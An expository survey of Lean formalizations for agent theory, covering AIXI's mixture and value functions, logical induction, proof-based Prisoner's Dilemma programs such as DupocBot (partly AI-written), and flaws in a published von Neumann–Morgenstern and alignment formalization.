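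The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem joins infinitely many turns into a single probability measure over infinite histories. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) describes how the theorem was added to Mathlib. Agent theory needs each kernel to receive the entire trajectory so far, not just the latest state, and the kernels in Mathlib's version do, despite the name "Markov kernel".

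Mathlib also has convergence theorems for martingales, which are random processes whose expected next value equals their current value. A Bayesian agent's probability for a fixed event is a martingale under the agent's own beliefs, so proofs that those beliefs converge often use these theorems. Other libraries build on this part of Mathlib. One of them, described in Zhang's *RL Theory in Lean*, covers reinforcement-learning algorithms and copies Mathlib's folder structure so that it will be easier to move into Mathlib later.

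The most extensive library seems to be *formal-mathfin*, which covers mathematical finance and fully proves 766 of its 804 listed results. Eleven of the others, including the law of the iterated logarithm for Brownian motion, assume a structure that already contains the textbook conclusion. The library labels these entries clearly, but an inventory that only counts theorem names would miss the difference.

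### Games, decisions and provability

*GameTheory (Lean 4)* describes a library for finite games. The library proves that mixed equilibria exist and that, when players remember what they have seen and done, randomizing once over whole plans is equivalent to randomizing at each move (Kuhn's theorem). It also covers repeated games and about 40 concepts such as dominance and correlated equilibrium.

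It also formalizes multi-agent influence diagrams, which are graphs with nodes for chance events, decisions and utilities. Some work on whether an agent has an incentive to resist correction uses such diagrams. The library excludes, by design, continuous strategies with non-discrete distributions and measure-theoretic probability. It lists nothing on players that are programs able to read each other's code.

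The library includes "one direction" of Arrow's impossibility theorem, the easy one, which states that a dictatorship satisfies two of Arrow's conditions. The theorem is famous for the converse, that with at least three alternatives only a dictatorship can satisfy those conditions.

Garg's EconCSLib covers auctions, matching markets, fair division and Markov decision processes (environments whose future depends only on the current state and action). Its ten shared components total about 95,000 lines, nearly all written by AI. The component for probability and stochastic processes accounts for 50,319 of these lines, and seven of the 14 papers import it.

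The Foundation library covers arithmetic and logic. Its documentation, Formalized Formal Logic's *Logic Formalization in Lean 4*, lists several theories of arithmetic, both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and GL, the modal logic of provability, whose characteristic axiom expresses Löb's theorem.

| Concept | Where it is formalized | What is missing | Agent theorem that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
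| Partial recursive functions and halting | Mathlib | Realistic running times | AIXI is not computable |
| Time-bounded Turing machines | Mathlib, CSLib, Complexitylib, Atlas | Proofs that the models agree up to polynomial time | No polynomial-time trader exploits a logical inductor |
| Kolmogorov complexity and semimeasures | Library by Milovanov | Environments that respond to actions | Error bounds for universal prediction (covered); dominance of AIXI's mixture |
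| Kernels and infinite histories | Mathlib | Environments that may stop | Long-run performance of a policy |
| Martingale convergence | Mathlib | Little, for discrete time | A Bayesian agent's beliefs settle down |
| Finite games | GameTheory | Players that are programs | Existence of mixed equilibria (covered); DupocBot |
| Influence diagrams | GameTheory | Theorems about incentives | Conditions for accepting correction |
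| Markov decision processes | EconCSLib | Environments that depend on the whole history | Optimal planning |
| Arithmetic and provability | Foundation | Proof length and program evaluation, which Duclaux and colleagues added | DupocBot |

Two of these libraries can be awkward to import together even when their definitions are compatible. GameTheory required Lean 4.30 in June, and Milovanov's library now requires Lean 4.35, so a project that needs both may first have to update one of them.

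### The mixture behind AIXI

AIXI is an idealized agent, proposed by Marcus Hutter, that plans over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give compact definitions of everything it needs. ("Formalizing" in their title means stating precisely on paper, not in Lean.)

Write *a* for a sequence of actions and *e* for an equally long sequence of percepts. An environment ν gives the probability ν(*e* ‖ *a*) of receiving the percepts *e* when the agent takes the actions *a*. The interaction may stop, so the probabilities of all possible next percepts can add up to less than the probability of getting that far. For every next action *a*′, the definition requires only that

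ν(*e* ‖ *a*) ≥ Σ_*e*′ ν(*ee*′ ‖ *aa*′),

and that the empty history has probability at most 1. A function with these properties is a chronological semimeasure. AIXI considers those that are lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate each value from below with estimates that never fall.

List these environments as ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on, and give each a positive weight *w*_*i*, with weights that add up to at most 1. One choice is *w*_*i* = 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)); another makes the weight depend on the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. AIXI's beliefs are the mixture

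ξ(*e* ‖ *a*) = Σ_*i* *w*_*i* ν_*i*(*e* ‖ *a*).

The dominance inequality states that, for every environment ν_*i* and all *e* and *a*,

ξ(*e* ‖ *a*) ≥ *w*_*i* ν_*i*(*e* ‖ *a*).

If ν_*i* is the true environment, AIXI therefore always assigns the actual percepts at least a fixed fraction of their true probability. The proof takes one step, because a sum of nonnegative terms is at least as large as each term. Mathlib already has that lemma for infinite sums.

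The hard part is listing the environments. Because there are only countably many programs, one can prove in Lean that a list exists without giving a program that produces it. The dominance inequality would still hold, but the mixture might no longer be lower semicomputable. That would undermine other results, such as the theorem in *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2018) that a program can approximate a nearly optimal version of AIXI in the limit. A faithful version needs a program that runs through all possible approximation procedures and holds back any increase that would break the defining inequality.

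| Object | Status in Lean |
|---|---|
| Finite sequences, sums and maxima | In Mathlib |
| Computable functions and codes for programs | In Mathlib |
| Lower-semicomputable semimeasures on bitstrings | Outside Mathlib, in Milovanov's library |
| Mixtures of them, with dominance | Outside Mathlib, in Milovanov's library |
| Chronological semimeasures | Not found |
| A program that lists the lower-semicomputable ones | Not found |
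| The mixture ξ | Not found; dominance is immediate once it exists |
| Proof that ξ is lower semicomputable | Not found |
| Value of a policy and the optimal policy | Not found for this setting; needs a choice of definition |
| Probability measure on infinite histories | In Mathlib, if the environment never stops |

Four searches found no Lean formalization of AIXI itself. The closest code they found was Milovanov's library, but they could easily have missed a private or poorly labeled project.

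Most of the missing objects resemble something that exists for plain sequences, but the sequence mixture itself does not seem directly reusable for AIXI by treating actions and percepts as one long string. Choosing actions with a random policy turns an environment into a distribution over strings. Recovering an environment from such a distribution requires dividing one probability by another, and the quotient of two lower-semicomputable functions need not be lower semicomputable. Wyeth and Hutter note that the correspondence between semimeasures over strings and those for environments therefore seems to fail for the class that AIXI uses.

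They also show that the shortcut produces a different agent. One example uses an environment that returns each action as the next percept. AIXI's mixture contains this environment, so by dominance it always gives the correct percepts at least some fixed positive probability. If one conditions the sequence mixture on the actions instead, there is an infinite sequence of actions along which that probability falls to 0. This happens because the sequence mixture learns about the actions as well as the environment, and unpredictable actions can spoil its predictions of the percepts. If a formalizer took the shortcut, the resulting mixture would compile and look right, but the dominance theorem would be false for it.

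### Choosing a value function

With a finite horizon and finitely many actions and percepts, AIXI's planning uses only finite sums and maxima, so it needs no measure theory. But there are two ways to add up the rewards, and they give different results when the interaction may stop.

In an invented example, an interaction has up to two rounds, and only the first gives a reward. Action A gives a reward of 1, after which the interaction stops with probability ½. Action B gives 0.6, and the interaction always continues. The recursive definition multiplies each reward by the probability of reaching it, so A is worth 1, B is worth 0.6, and the agent should choose A. The iterative definition adds up the rewards in each complete two-round history and weights the total by that history's probability. A is then worth only 0.5, because half of its probability never reaches the second round, so the agent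 should choose B.

The two definitions agree for ordinary probability distributions. But according to *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, none of the conditional distributions in AIXI's mixture add up to 1, so a formalizer has to choose between the two definitions.

The choice depends partly on what the missing probability means. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses earlier work that treats it as the agent's chance of dying, meaning that the agent enters a permanent state where the reward is always 0. If all other rewards are negative, the agent would rather die. One can also treat the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next, which leads to a theory of imprecise probabilities.

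The death reading would be convenient in Lean because adding a "dead" state makes the probabilities add up to exactly 1, as Mathlib's Ionescu-Tulcea theorem requires. But that convenience doesn't make it the right account of what AIXI should value. A stronger prover could prove theorems under either reading without settling which one to use.

The weights raise a smaller problem of the same type. Papers often replace the mixture with a sum over programs, in which a program of length *l* has weight 2^−*l*. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that for sequence prediction the two versions agree up to a constant factor. A constant factor doesn't affect dominance, which allows one, but it can change which action is optimal, so a theorem about what AIXI does has to specify the version.

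### What logical induction would need

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defined logical induction with an imaginary market, in which prices serve as probabilities and change each day as proofs come in. The definition has four parts:

1. A deductive process is a program that has listed a finite set *D*_*n* of theorems by day *n* and eventually lists every theorem.
2. The market sets a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence every day. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true and 0 otherwise.
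3. A trader names its orders each day as a continuous function of the prices so far. It must produce this function in time polynomial in *n*.
4. The trader's plausible values on day *n* are what its holdings would be worth, after costs, under every assignment of true and false that is propositionally consistent with *D*_*n*.

A trader exploits the market if the plausible values of the trader's holdings, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. The main theorem is that a program can compute such a market.

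None of the libraries above lists logical induction, though someone may have formalized it elsewhere. Mathlib and Foundation both have formulas and theories, and Mathlib can express that a program lists the theorems. Prices, orders and plausible values would need new definitions, but these look short. Polynomial time already has several definitions, so the formalizer would have to pick a machine model and decide how a machine writes down an order.

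One of the existence proof's two main steps is to combine all polynomial-time traders into a single trader, with limits on how much each can lose. No program can decide whether an arbitrary program runs in polynomial time, so the proof lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and stops each program at its limit. Complexitylib's universal machine looks useful here.

The other step is to find prices at which the combined trader can't profit. Take any prices, raise the price of whatever the trader buys and lower the price of whatever it sells, but keep every price between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at 1 and sells only at 0, so it can't gain whatever turns out to be true. (A program can search for rational prices that are close enough.)

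Lyu and Li's version of Brouwer's theorem, for products of simplices, fits this step well because a list of prices between 0 and 1 is a point in a product of line segments, which are one-dimensional simplices. They wrote it for equilibria in games, but it already covers one of the less elementary parts of the proof.

Formalizing a later theorem about logical inductors would use several of these libraries. The theorem states that, for an infinite sequence of bits on which the theory places no constraints, the limiting price of "the sequence begins with *x*" is always at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the universal semimeasure gives to *x*. A formalizer would naturally take the sentences from Foundation, the traders' time limits from one of the machine models, and the semimeasure from Milovanov's library.

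Milovanov's library represents finite objects as bitstrings and decoding machines as partial functions, while Complexitylib uses multitape machines. The proof would need translations between these representations, and from Foundation's formulas into strings that a machine can process. Writing these translations suits an AI prover better than choosing AIXI's value function, because one can state as a theorem exactly what a correct translation must preserve.

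## Formalizations of agents that reason by proof

AIXI and logical induction apparently have no Lean formalizations yet, but three Lean projects from 2026 cover programs that cooperate on the basis of proofs. One of these projects builds the whole theory from a concrete system of arithmetic, and its records show how much supporting theory the DupocBot theorem required and who wrote it.

### Why two proof-searching programs cooperate

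In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. This can change if the players submit programs that read each other's source code and play for them. The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and neither player would gain by submitting a different program. But two CliqueBots defect against each other if their code differs even trivially. A program could simulate its opponent instead of comparing code, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

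*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and otherwise defects. If everything that Peano arithmetic proves is true, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

It is hard to guess what two FairBots do against each other. Each searches for a proof about the other, so both searches seem bound to fail. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about a version with a limit on proof length. All of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

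In fact, both programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem. The theorem states that if Peano arithmetic proves □*p* → *p*, then it proves *p*, where □*p* is the arithmetical sentence that *p* has a proof in Peano arithmetic.

Let *A* be the sentence that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* the sentence that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The second FairBot cooperates if *A* has a proof, so □*A* → *B*. Likewise, □*B* → *A*.
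2. If "*A* and *B*" has a proof, then so does each part. By step 1, both *A* and *B* are then true. So □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
3. Peano arithmetic can prove step 2, so by Löb's theorem it proves "*A* and *B*".
4. Each program's search therefore succeeds, and both cooperate.

The argument uses only the rule that each program follows, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages.

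Löb's theorem has a short proof too. Assume that Peano arithmetic proves □*p* → *p*.

1. Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences gives a sentence ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → *p*.
2. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then □ψ → *p* has one, because it is equivalent to ψ. The sentence □ψ also has a proof, which consists of checking the proof of ψ. Together these give a proof of *p*, and by assumption *p* is then true.
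3. Step 2 establishes □ψ → *p*, which is equivalent to ψ. So ψ now has a proof.
4. Since ψ has a proof, □ψ holds, and *p* follows.

Step 2 uses inner necessitation (□ψ → □□ψ), the rule that if a sentence is provable, then it is provable that it is provable. This rule takes one line here but accounts for most of the code in the largest Lean project.

### PrudentBot and modal agents

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, even though FairBot could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

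Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot takes a stronger theory than Peano arithmetic. FairBot defects because no proof exists that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so proving that a sentence has no proof in a theory also proves that the theory is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore looks for the proof about DefectBot in PA+1, which is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot then cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

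Barasz and colleagues use the term "modal agent" for a program whose action depends only on which sentences about its opponent's behavior are provable. Formulas of the provability logic GL can therefore describe these agents, and an algorithm can work out what any two of them do against each other. Two members of the group wrote a program that checked their paper's results.

Formalizing the theory inside GL requires no Gödel codes, derivations or proof lengths. Much of the logic is also already available in another proof assistant, HOL Light. Brogi (2023) presented a library that covers GL's axioms, its models and a procedure for deciding which formulas are theorems.

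### A limit on proof length

FairBot considers proofs of any length, so nobody could build it as defined. Barasz and colleagues noted that logicians know versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and left the corresponding programs to the reader. Critch worked out such a version and applied it to a FairBot that considers only proofs of up to *k* symbols. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies the same kind of program under the name DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

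With a limit, each step in the proof of Löb's theorem has a cost in symbols:

- Combining a proof of *p* → *q* with a proof of *p* gives a proof of *q* whose length is the sum of the two, plus a constant.
- Applying a general theorem to a particular number *k* adds about log *k* symbols, if the system writes numbers in binary.
- If *p* has a proof of ℓ symbols, then proving that it has one takes up to *E*(ℓ) symbols, where the function *E* depends on the proof system.

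Critch's theorem concerns a sentence *p*(*k*) that contains a number *k*. Suppose arithmetic proves, for all *k*, that *p*(*k*) is true if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) symbols. If *f*(*k*) grows faster than *E* applied to any fixed multiple of log *k*, then arithmetic proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

For DupocBot, *p*(*k*) is the sentence that two copies with limit *k* cooperate, and *f*(*k*) is *k*. The proof of the self-referential sentence changes with *k* only where *k* is written out, so its length grows only like log *k*. This leaves a lot of room below *k* for the overhead *E*.

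Critch didn't prove how fast *E* grows, but thought it reasonable to expect linear growth in practical proof systems. Critch, Dennis and Russell later included linear growth in a list of assumptions about the proof system, and stating it on paper takes about a sentence.

### Berns's library and the workshop project

ModalAgents, part of A. M. Berns's Lean library Formalized Agent Foundations, covers the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues. According to Duclaux and colleagues, its provability is unbounded, and it has no proof lengths and no evaluator for running programs. It can therefore express the theorem about two FairBots but not the one about two DupocBots. It isn't clear how long the work took or how much of it AI systems wrote.

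*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, does put a limit on proof search. It covers nine programs, which make 45 matchups, including each program against a copy of itself. People wrote the Lean proofs of the outcomes. An AI pipeline then proved 40 of the 45 outcomes again on its own.

This amounts to a small test of a prover on agent theory, and 89% is a good result. The prover started with the definitions and with supporting theory written by people, so the test doesn't show whether it could have built that theory itself. People also already knew that each of the 45 theorems had a proof.

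The abstract doesn't specify whether the project constructs bounded provability from arithmetic or assumes the properties it needs. Work by Duclaux and colleagues shows that this choice can change a project's size severalfold.

### A concrete proof system

Duclaux and colleagues added no axioms to Lean's standard three, so they had to construct everything the other papers had assumed about the proof system. Their system, S, is Peano arithmetic with two extra constants, one for cooperation and one for defection. Under an extra axiom, one constant is 0 and the other is 1, but the axiom doesn't specify which is which.

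Duclaux and colleagues also had to define proof length. In Foundation, a proof is a tree with a finite set of formulas at each node. They count every symbol at every node, plus the symbols in any term used as an example to prove an existential statement. If those terms were not counted, infinitely many proofs could fit under the same limit, and a program could never finish its search.

An evaluator defines what each program plays. It doesn't run the proof searches, which would take far too long. It only specifies that a search succeeds if a short enough proof exists, and someone then has to prove in Lean whether one does. Three methods settle most matchups:

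- **Soundness.** Everything S proves is true. The claim that DefectBot cooperates is false, so DupocBot never finds a proof of it and defects.
- **Completeness.** S proves every sentence that is true in all models of its axioms. One such sentence is that CooperateBot cooperates with DupocBot for every *k*. Its proof has some fixed length, and applying it to one value of *k* adds only about log *k* symbols. DupocBot therefore finds a proof when *k* is large, and cooperates.
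- **Löb's theorem with a length limit.** This method handles matchups in which the truth of a claim depends on the search for its proof, such as DupocBot against itself.

Soundness gives results for every *k*. The other two methods show that a threshold exists but don't compute it.

Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models wrote most of the Lean code, working from definitions and statements designed by humans. The code contains about 11,000 theorems and lemmas and was added on 23 separate days.

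| Step | Days with new code | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Proof system, programs, and Löb's theorem with inner necessitation assumed | 4 | 23,000 |
| Proof of inner necessitation with length limits | 5 | 96,000 |
| Outcomes for 12 programs | 8 | 20,000 |
| Programs with partial information | 2 | 14,000 |
| Reading guide and audit | 5 | 6,000 |

The first step established the DupocBot theorem, assuming that inner necessitation holds with a suitable bound on *E*. Proving that assumption took 96,000 lines, or 60% of the project. The assumption takes up almost no space in the papers that rely on it, like the Jordan curve theorem in Wiedijk's example.

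Critch, Dennis and Russell had assumed a linear bound, but the agents proved a weaker one in Lean, where *E* is a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough because the argument applies *E* only to proofs whose length is at most a power of log *k*, though it may make the threshold for *k* very high. As a rough illustration, ignoring all constants, (log₂ *k*)^16 stays below *k* only once *k* exceeds about 3 × 10^32. The theorem shows that two copies cooperate for large enough *k*, but it doesn't show that running them is feasible.

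Readers can understand what the DupocBot theorem means without reading the 96,000 lines, because none of the ten definitions in the trusted base depends on how the agents proved the lemma. A file in the repository restates these definitions for ordinary numbers and goes through the main theorems.

### Cooperation without the expensive lemma

A different kind of program might not need that lemma. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* uses a lemma by James Payor to prove that a group of programs cooperates. Let *x* be the sentence that everyone cooperates. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof of □*x* → *x*, instead of a proof that the others cooperate.

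1. If *x* is true, then □*x* → *x* is true as well, whatever □*x* says. So if *x* has a proof, □*x* → *x* has one too.
2. A proof of □*x* → *x* makes every program cooperate, which makes *x* true. With step 1, this means that □*x* → *x*.
3. The first two steps are themselves a proof of □*x* → *x*. The programs find it, and all of them cooperate.

The argument needs neither the self-referential sentence ψ nor inner necessitation. By the post's estimate, it is roughly three times as efficient, in proof length or complexity, as arguments that use Löb's theorem.

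A length-limited version of the argument would still have to account for the length added by combining proofs and by applying general theorems to particular numbers, but it seems to avoid the step that took 96,000 lines. Nobody seems to have formalized such a version, and the argument doesn't help with DupocBot, which follows a different rule. Still, researchers who mainly want some verified example of robust cooperation could choose the program that is easier to verify, so how much theory is missing depends partly on which theorem they formalize.

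### DupocBot against CupodBot

CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule. It defects if it finds a proof of at most *k* symbols that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. Critch, Dennis and Russell had listed the outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues solved it for S by swapping the two actions, which they call transposition:

1. Take any proof in S and swap the constants for cooperation and defection throughout. The result is a valid proof of the swapped sentence, because the axioms treat the two constants alike. It has the same length, because every symbol counts as one.
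2. Swapping the actions in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, and the other way around.
3. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. Swapping everything turns this into a proof that DupocBot defects against CupodBot, which is what CupodBot looks for. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would then have a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and everything S proves is true. So this can't happen.
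5. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every *k*.

The argument needs no estimate of proof lengths, but it depends on how sentences refer to programs. If a sentence referred to DupocBot by a fixed code number, swapping the two action constants would leave that number unchanged, and the new sentence would still refer to DupocBot instead of CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues therefore gave each program a name that contains the action constants, so that swapping them turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's. They named formulas that appear inside other formulas in the same way.

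People designed the ten definitions in the trusted base, which include these naming rules. Critch, Dennis and Russell left the proof system unspecified, but this proof relies on one that treats the two actions symmetrically, so the definitions were part of the solution. A less symmetrical system would require adapting this argument or finding another.

Duclaux and colleagues also corrected an example in the 2022 paper in which DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every program once *k* is large enough.

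DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of a sentence equivalent to "I defect or my opponent defects". A proof that DIMCID defects gives a proof of this sentence, so by Löb's theorem DIMCID defects. The correction takes only a few lines, so a careful reader could have found the mistake without Lean.

### Nine matchups without an answer

The 12 programs make 78 matchups, again including each program against itself. Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of them. The other nine depend on a question about proof length that, as far as they know, nobody has answered.

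One of the nine involves CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with every program except CupodBot. It looks for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and defects if it finds one. It finds no such proof against DupocBot, because the claim is false, so it cooperates. DupocBot should cooperate too if it can prove in at most *k* symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates. But CupodTrollBot cooperates only because its search fails, so DupocBot needs a short proof that the sentence "DupocBot is CupodBot" has no proof of at most *k* symbols.

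When a proof search fails, there isn't always a short proof that it failed. Suppose a program called AntiBot plays against itself. It searches for a proof of at most *k* symbols that it defects, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof would be wrong. So it finds none and defects. If S could prove in at most *k* symbols that this search fails, that would give AntiBot a proof that it defects, and the search would have succeeded.

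AntiBot shows that some failures have no short proof but doesn't settle the case of CupodTrollBot, which depends on consistency. Let Con(*n*) be the sentence that no proof of at most *n* symbols ends in a contradiction. A proof of a contradiction can be extended slightly to prove any sentence, so a proof that some sentence has no short proof is in effect a proof of Con(*n*) for an *n* slightly below *k*.

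Gödel's second theorem doesn't rule this out, because Con(*n*) is about a finite number of proofs, and S can prove it for any particular *n* by checking them all, though that proof would be enormously long. Friedman and Pudlák showed that a proof of Con(*n*) needs at least *n*^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0. It is still unknown whether Con(*n*) has a proof of about *n* symbols, a question Duclaux and colleagues call the bounded consistency problem.

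If DupocBot finds no proof, it defects against CupodTrollBot, which cooperates. For each of the nine matchups, the Lean code proves what happens if the relevant proof searches succeed and what happens if they fail.

Larger libraries wouldn't settle these cases, because a library can only supply results that somebody has proved. A stronger prover might, but it would have to solve a research problem instead of formalizing a known proof. Claude did this for the Riemann hypothesis under an expert's guidance, so we should no longer assume a problem is out of reach just because it is open.

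The question arises partly because both programs have the same limit. With a much larger limit, DupocBot could find even a very long proof that CupodTrollBot's search fails.

The same question affects PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues formalized a version that uses S and the same limit *k* for both of its proofs. Two copies cooperate if certain proof searches succeed, which would require short proofs of consistency, and defect otherwise. The outcome against DupocBot is uncertain in the same way. Cooperation with itself and with FairBot were two of the main reasons for designing PrudentBot, and it achieves both in the 2014 theory.

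Barasz and colleagues expected their theorems to carry over to programs with length limits, given "the right parameters", and they may well be right. One could let PrudentBot use a stronger theory for the proof about DefectBot, as the original does, or give the search for that proof a larger length limit. But these are different programs, and even with a better library or prover, someone would have to decide which is the proper bounded version of PrudentBot.

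### The project without Foundation

Duclaux and colleagues used Foundation's first-order arithmetic, its Gödel codes, and its formula stating that one number codes a proof of the sentence coded by another. Ecosyste.ms' *Formalized Formal Logic*, a record of the Foundation repository, dates the repository's creation to February 2023, about three and a half years before the version that Duclaux and colleagues used.

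Starting without Foundation might have added less than three and a half years. Saitou and Noguchi did the main work on incompleteness without AI-generated code, and the library also covers several other logics that programs like DupocBot don't need.

The 96,000 lines suggest that the agents could have built some of the missing theory themselves. Foundation's proof of Gödel's second theorem relies on inner necessitation without length limits. The agents proved a harder version that also counts symbols. Both projects reason about models of arithmetic. If the agents could write the harder version in five days of recorded work, they could perhaps have written the easier one too. But they had Foundation's definitions and lemmas to build on, and a finished proof of the easier version to learn from. Without these, they might have chosen poor codes early on and had to start again.

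A replacement written by AI would also have needed more review, though perhaps not much more. Lean can check some of the definitions indirectly. For example, one can prove that the sentences derivable under a formal definition of "derivation" are exactly those true in every model, which shows that the definition makes the right sentences provable, no matter who wrote it. One can also prove that □_*k* *p* is true exactly when *p* has a derivation of at most *k* symbols, and a mistake in the codes would make that proof fail. The definition of length has no comparable test, so a person has to judge whether it counts the right things, but that definition was new in any case.

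The timing doesn't separate the two explanations either. Critch's theorem dates from 2016, and apparently nobody formalized it in the next ten years. Saitou and Noguchi finished their main work in 2025, and agents that could write 96,000 lines in a few days followed in 2026. The project had to wait for at least one of these, but it could have been either. Perhaps few people had tried, since the field is small and its papers treated the length-limited case as routine. The workshop project suggests that people could prove the outcomes of individual matchups by hand once they had a framework.

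A smaller version of the experiment with Foundation hidden could remove only its proof of inner necessitation without length limits, along with everything that depends on that proof, and ask the agents to prove the result again from the remaining definitions. A failure would suggest that the agents had depended on Foundation for more than its definitions. A success would be less informative, because the models may remember Foundation's code.

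## Formalizations of decision theory, shared knowledge and corrigibility

Theorems about rational choice and shared knowledge need far less supporting theory than the DupocBot theorem. With finitely many outcomes, they need little beyond the real numbers and finite sums. The main risk is then a mistake in the definitions, and one published formalization has such a mistake in an axiom.

### The expected utility theorem

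Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalized the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for a finite set of outcomes. A lottery gives each outcome a probability. Mixing lotteries *p* and *r* with weight α, where α is between 0 and 1, gives the lottery α*p* + (1 − α)*r*. Write *p* ≽ *q* if the agent considers *p* at least as good as *q*, and *p* ≻ *q* if *p* ≽ *q* holds but *q* ≽ *p* doesn't. The four axioms usually say:

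1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, *p* ≽ *q* or *q* ≽ *p*.
2. Transitivity: if *p* ≽ *q* and *q* ≽ *r*, then *p* ≽ *r*.
3. Continuity: if *p* ≻ *q* ≻ *r*, then some mixture of *p* and *r* is better than *q* and another is worse, with weights strictly between 0 and 1.
4. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.

The theorem states that such an agent has a utility function *u* for which

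*p* ≽ *q* exactly when Σ_*x* *p*(*x*)*u*(*x*) ≥ Σ_*x* *q*(*x*)*u*(*x*).

Any other utility function that represents the same preferences is *au* + *b*, for some positive *a* and some *b*.

To construct *u*, Li gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility *u*(*x*) of any other outcome *x* is the unique probability α at which the agent is indifferent between getting *x* for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability α and the worst otherwise. Independence then allows Li to replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent mixture. This reduces the whole lottery to one between the best and worst outcomes, where the probability of the best equals the original lottery's expected utility.

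Mathlib supplied the real numbers, finite sums, and tactics that prove linear inequalities. Li says it also supplied measure theory and topology, but the definitions of lotteries and preferences use neither. Li had to define lotteries, mixtures and the preference axioms, and prove a few lemmas about mixtures.

### One axiom that is too strong

Li's continuity axiom differs from the usual one. It requires only *p* ≽ *q* ≽ *r* and *p* ≻ *r*, so it also applies when *q* is the same lottery as *p*. This rules out nearly every agent:

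1. Suppose the agent strictly prefers some *p* to some *r*. Apply the axiom with *q* = *p*. It says that some mixture of *p* and *r* is strictly better than *p*.
2. By independence, replacing part of *p* with the worse lottery *r* makes it worse. So *p* is strictly better than that mixture.
3. Both can't be true, so the agent doesn't strictly prefer any lottery to any other.

The only agent that satisfies the axioms as printed is therefore indifferent between all lotteries. The theorem is true of that agent, whose utility function is constant, but it doesn't cover any agent that prefers one lottery to another. The kernel accepts the proof because it is valid.

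A misprint seems unlikely, since the paper gives the axiom in this form several times, in words and in Lean. Li presents it as more precise than the classical version. An easy repair is to require *p* ≻ *q* and *q* ≻ *r*. The proof would then have to handle ties separately, which shouldn't take much work.

Li set out to check that preferences based on a utility function satisfy all the axioms, but the printed proof covers only independence. Checking continuity too would have exposed the mistake, because the check would have failed for every utility function that isn't constant. The paper's sample preferences over stocks pass only because they rank all lotteries equally.

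### A definition of alignment that excludes nothing

Li goes on to define what it means for an AI system's preferences to be aligned with human ones. The system must satisfy the preference axioms and have a utility function that represents its preferences. The definition also includes a relation *H* for human preferences and two further conditions:

- Deference: if *H*(*p*, *r*) implies *H*(*q*, *r*) for every *r*, then the AI has *p* ≽ *q*.
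- Safety: if *p* gives a catastrophic outcome any positive probability, then there is some *q* with *q* ≽ *p*.

Under the axioms as printed, an AI counts as aligned only if it is indifferent between everything, including catastrophes. Suppose instead that someone has repaired the continuity axiom.

The deference condition is then backwards. Its premise says that whenever humans rank *p* at least as high as something, they also rank *q* at least as high as that thing, which implies that they rank *q* at least as high as *p*. But the condition requires the AI to rank *p* at least as high as *q*. Li's explanation in words gives the correct direction. If the humans maximize expected utility, the only AI systems that meet the condition as coded are indifferent to everything or have preferences exactly opposite to the humans'.

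The condition is also easy to avoid, because whoever applies the definition can choose *H*, and nothing ties it to actual humans. If *H*(*x*, *y*) is true only when *x* and *y* are the same lottery, then the premise holds only when *p* and *q* are the same, and the AI only has to rank *p* at least as high as *p*. Reversing the direction wouldn't change this.

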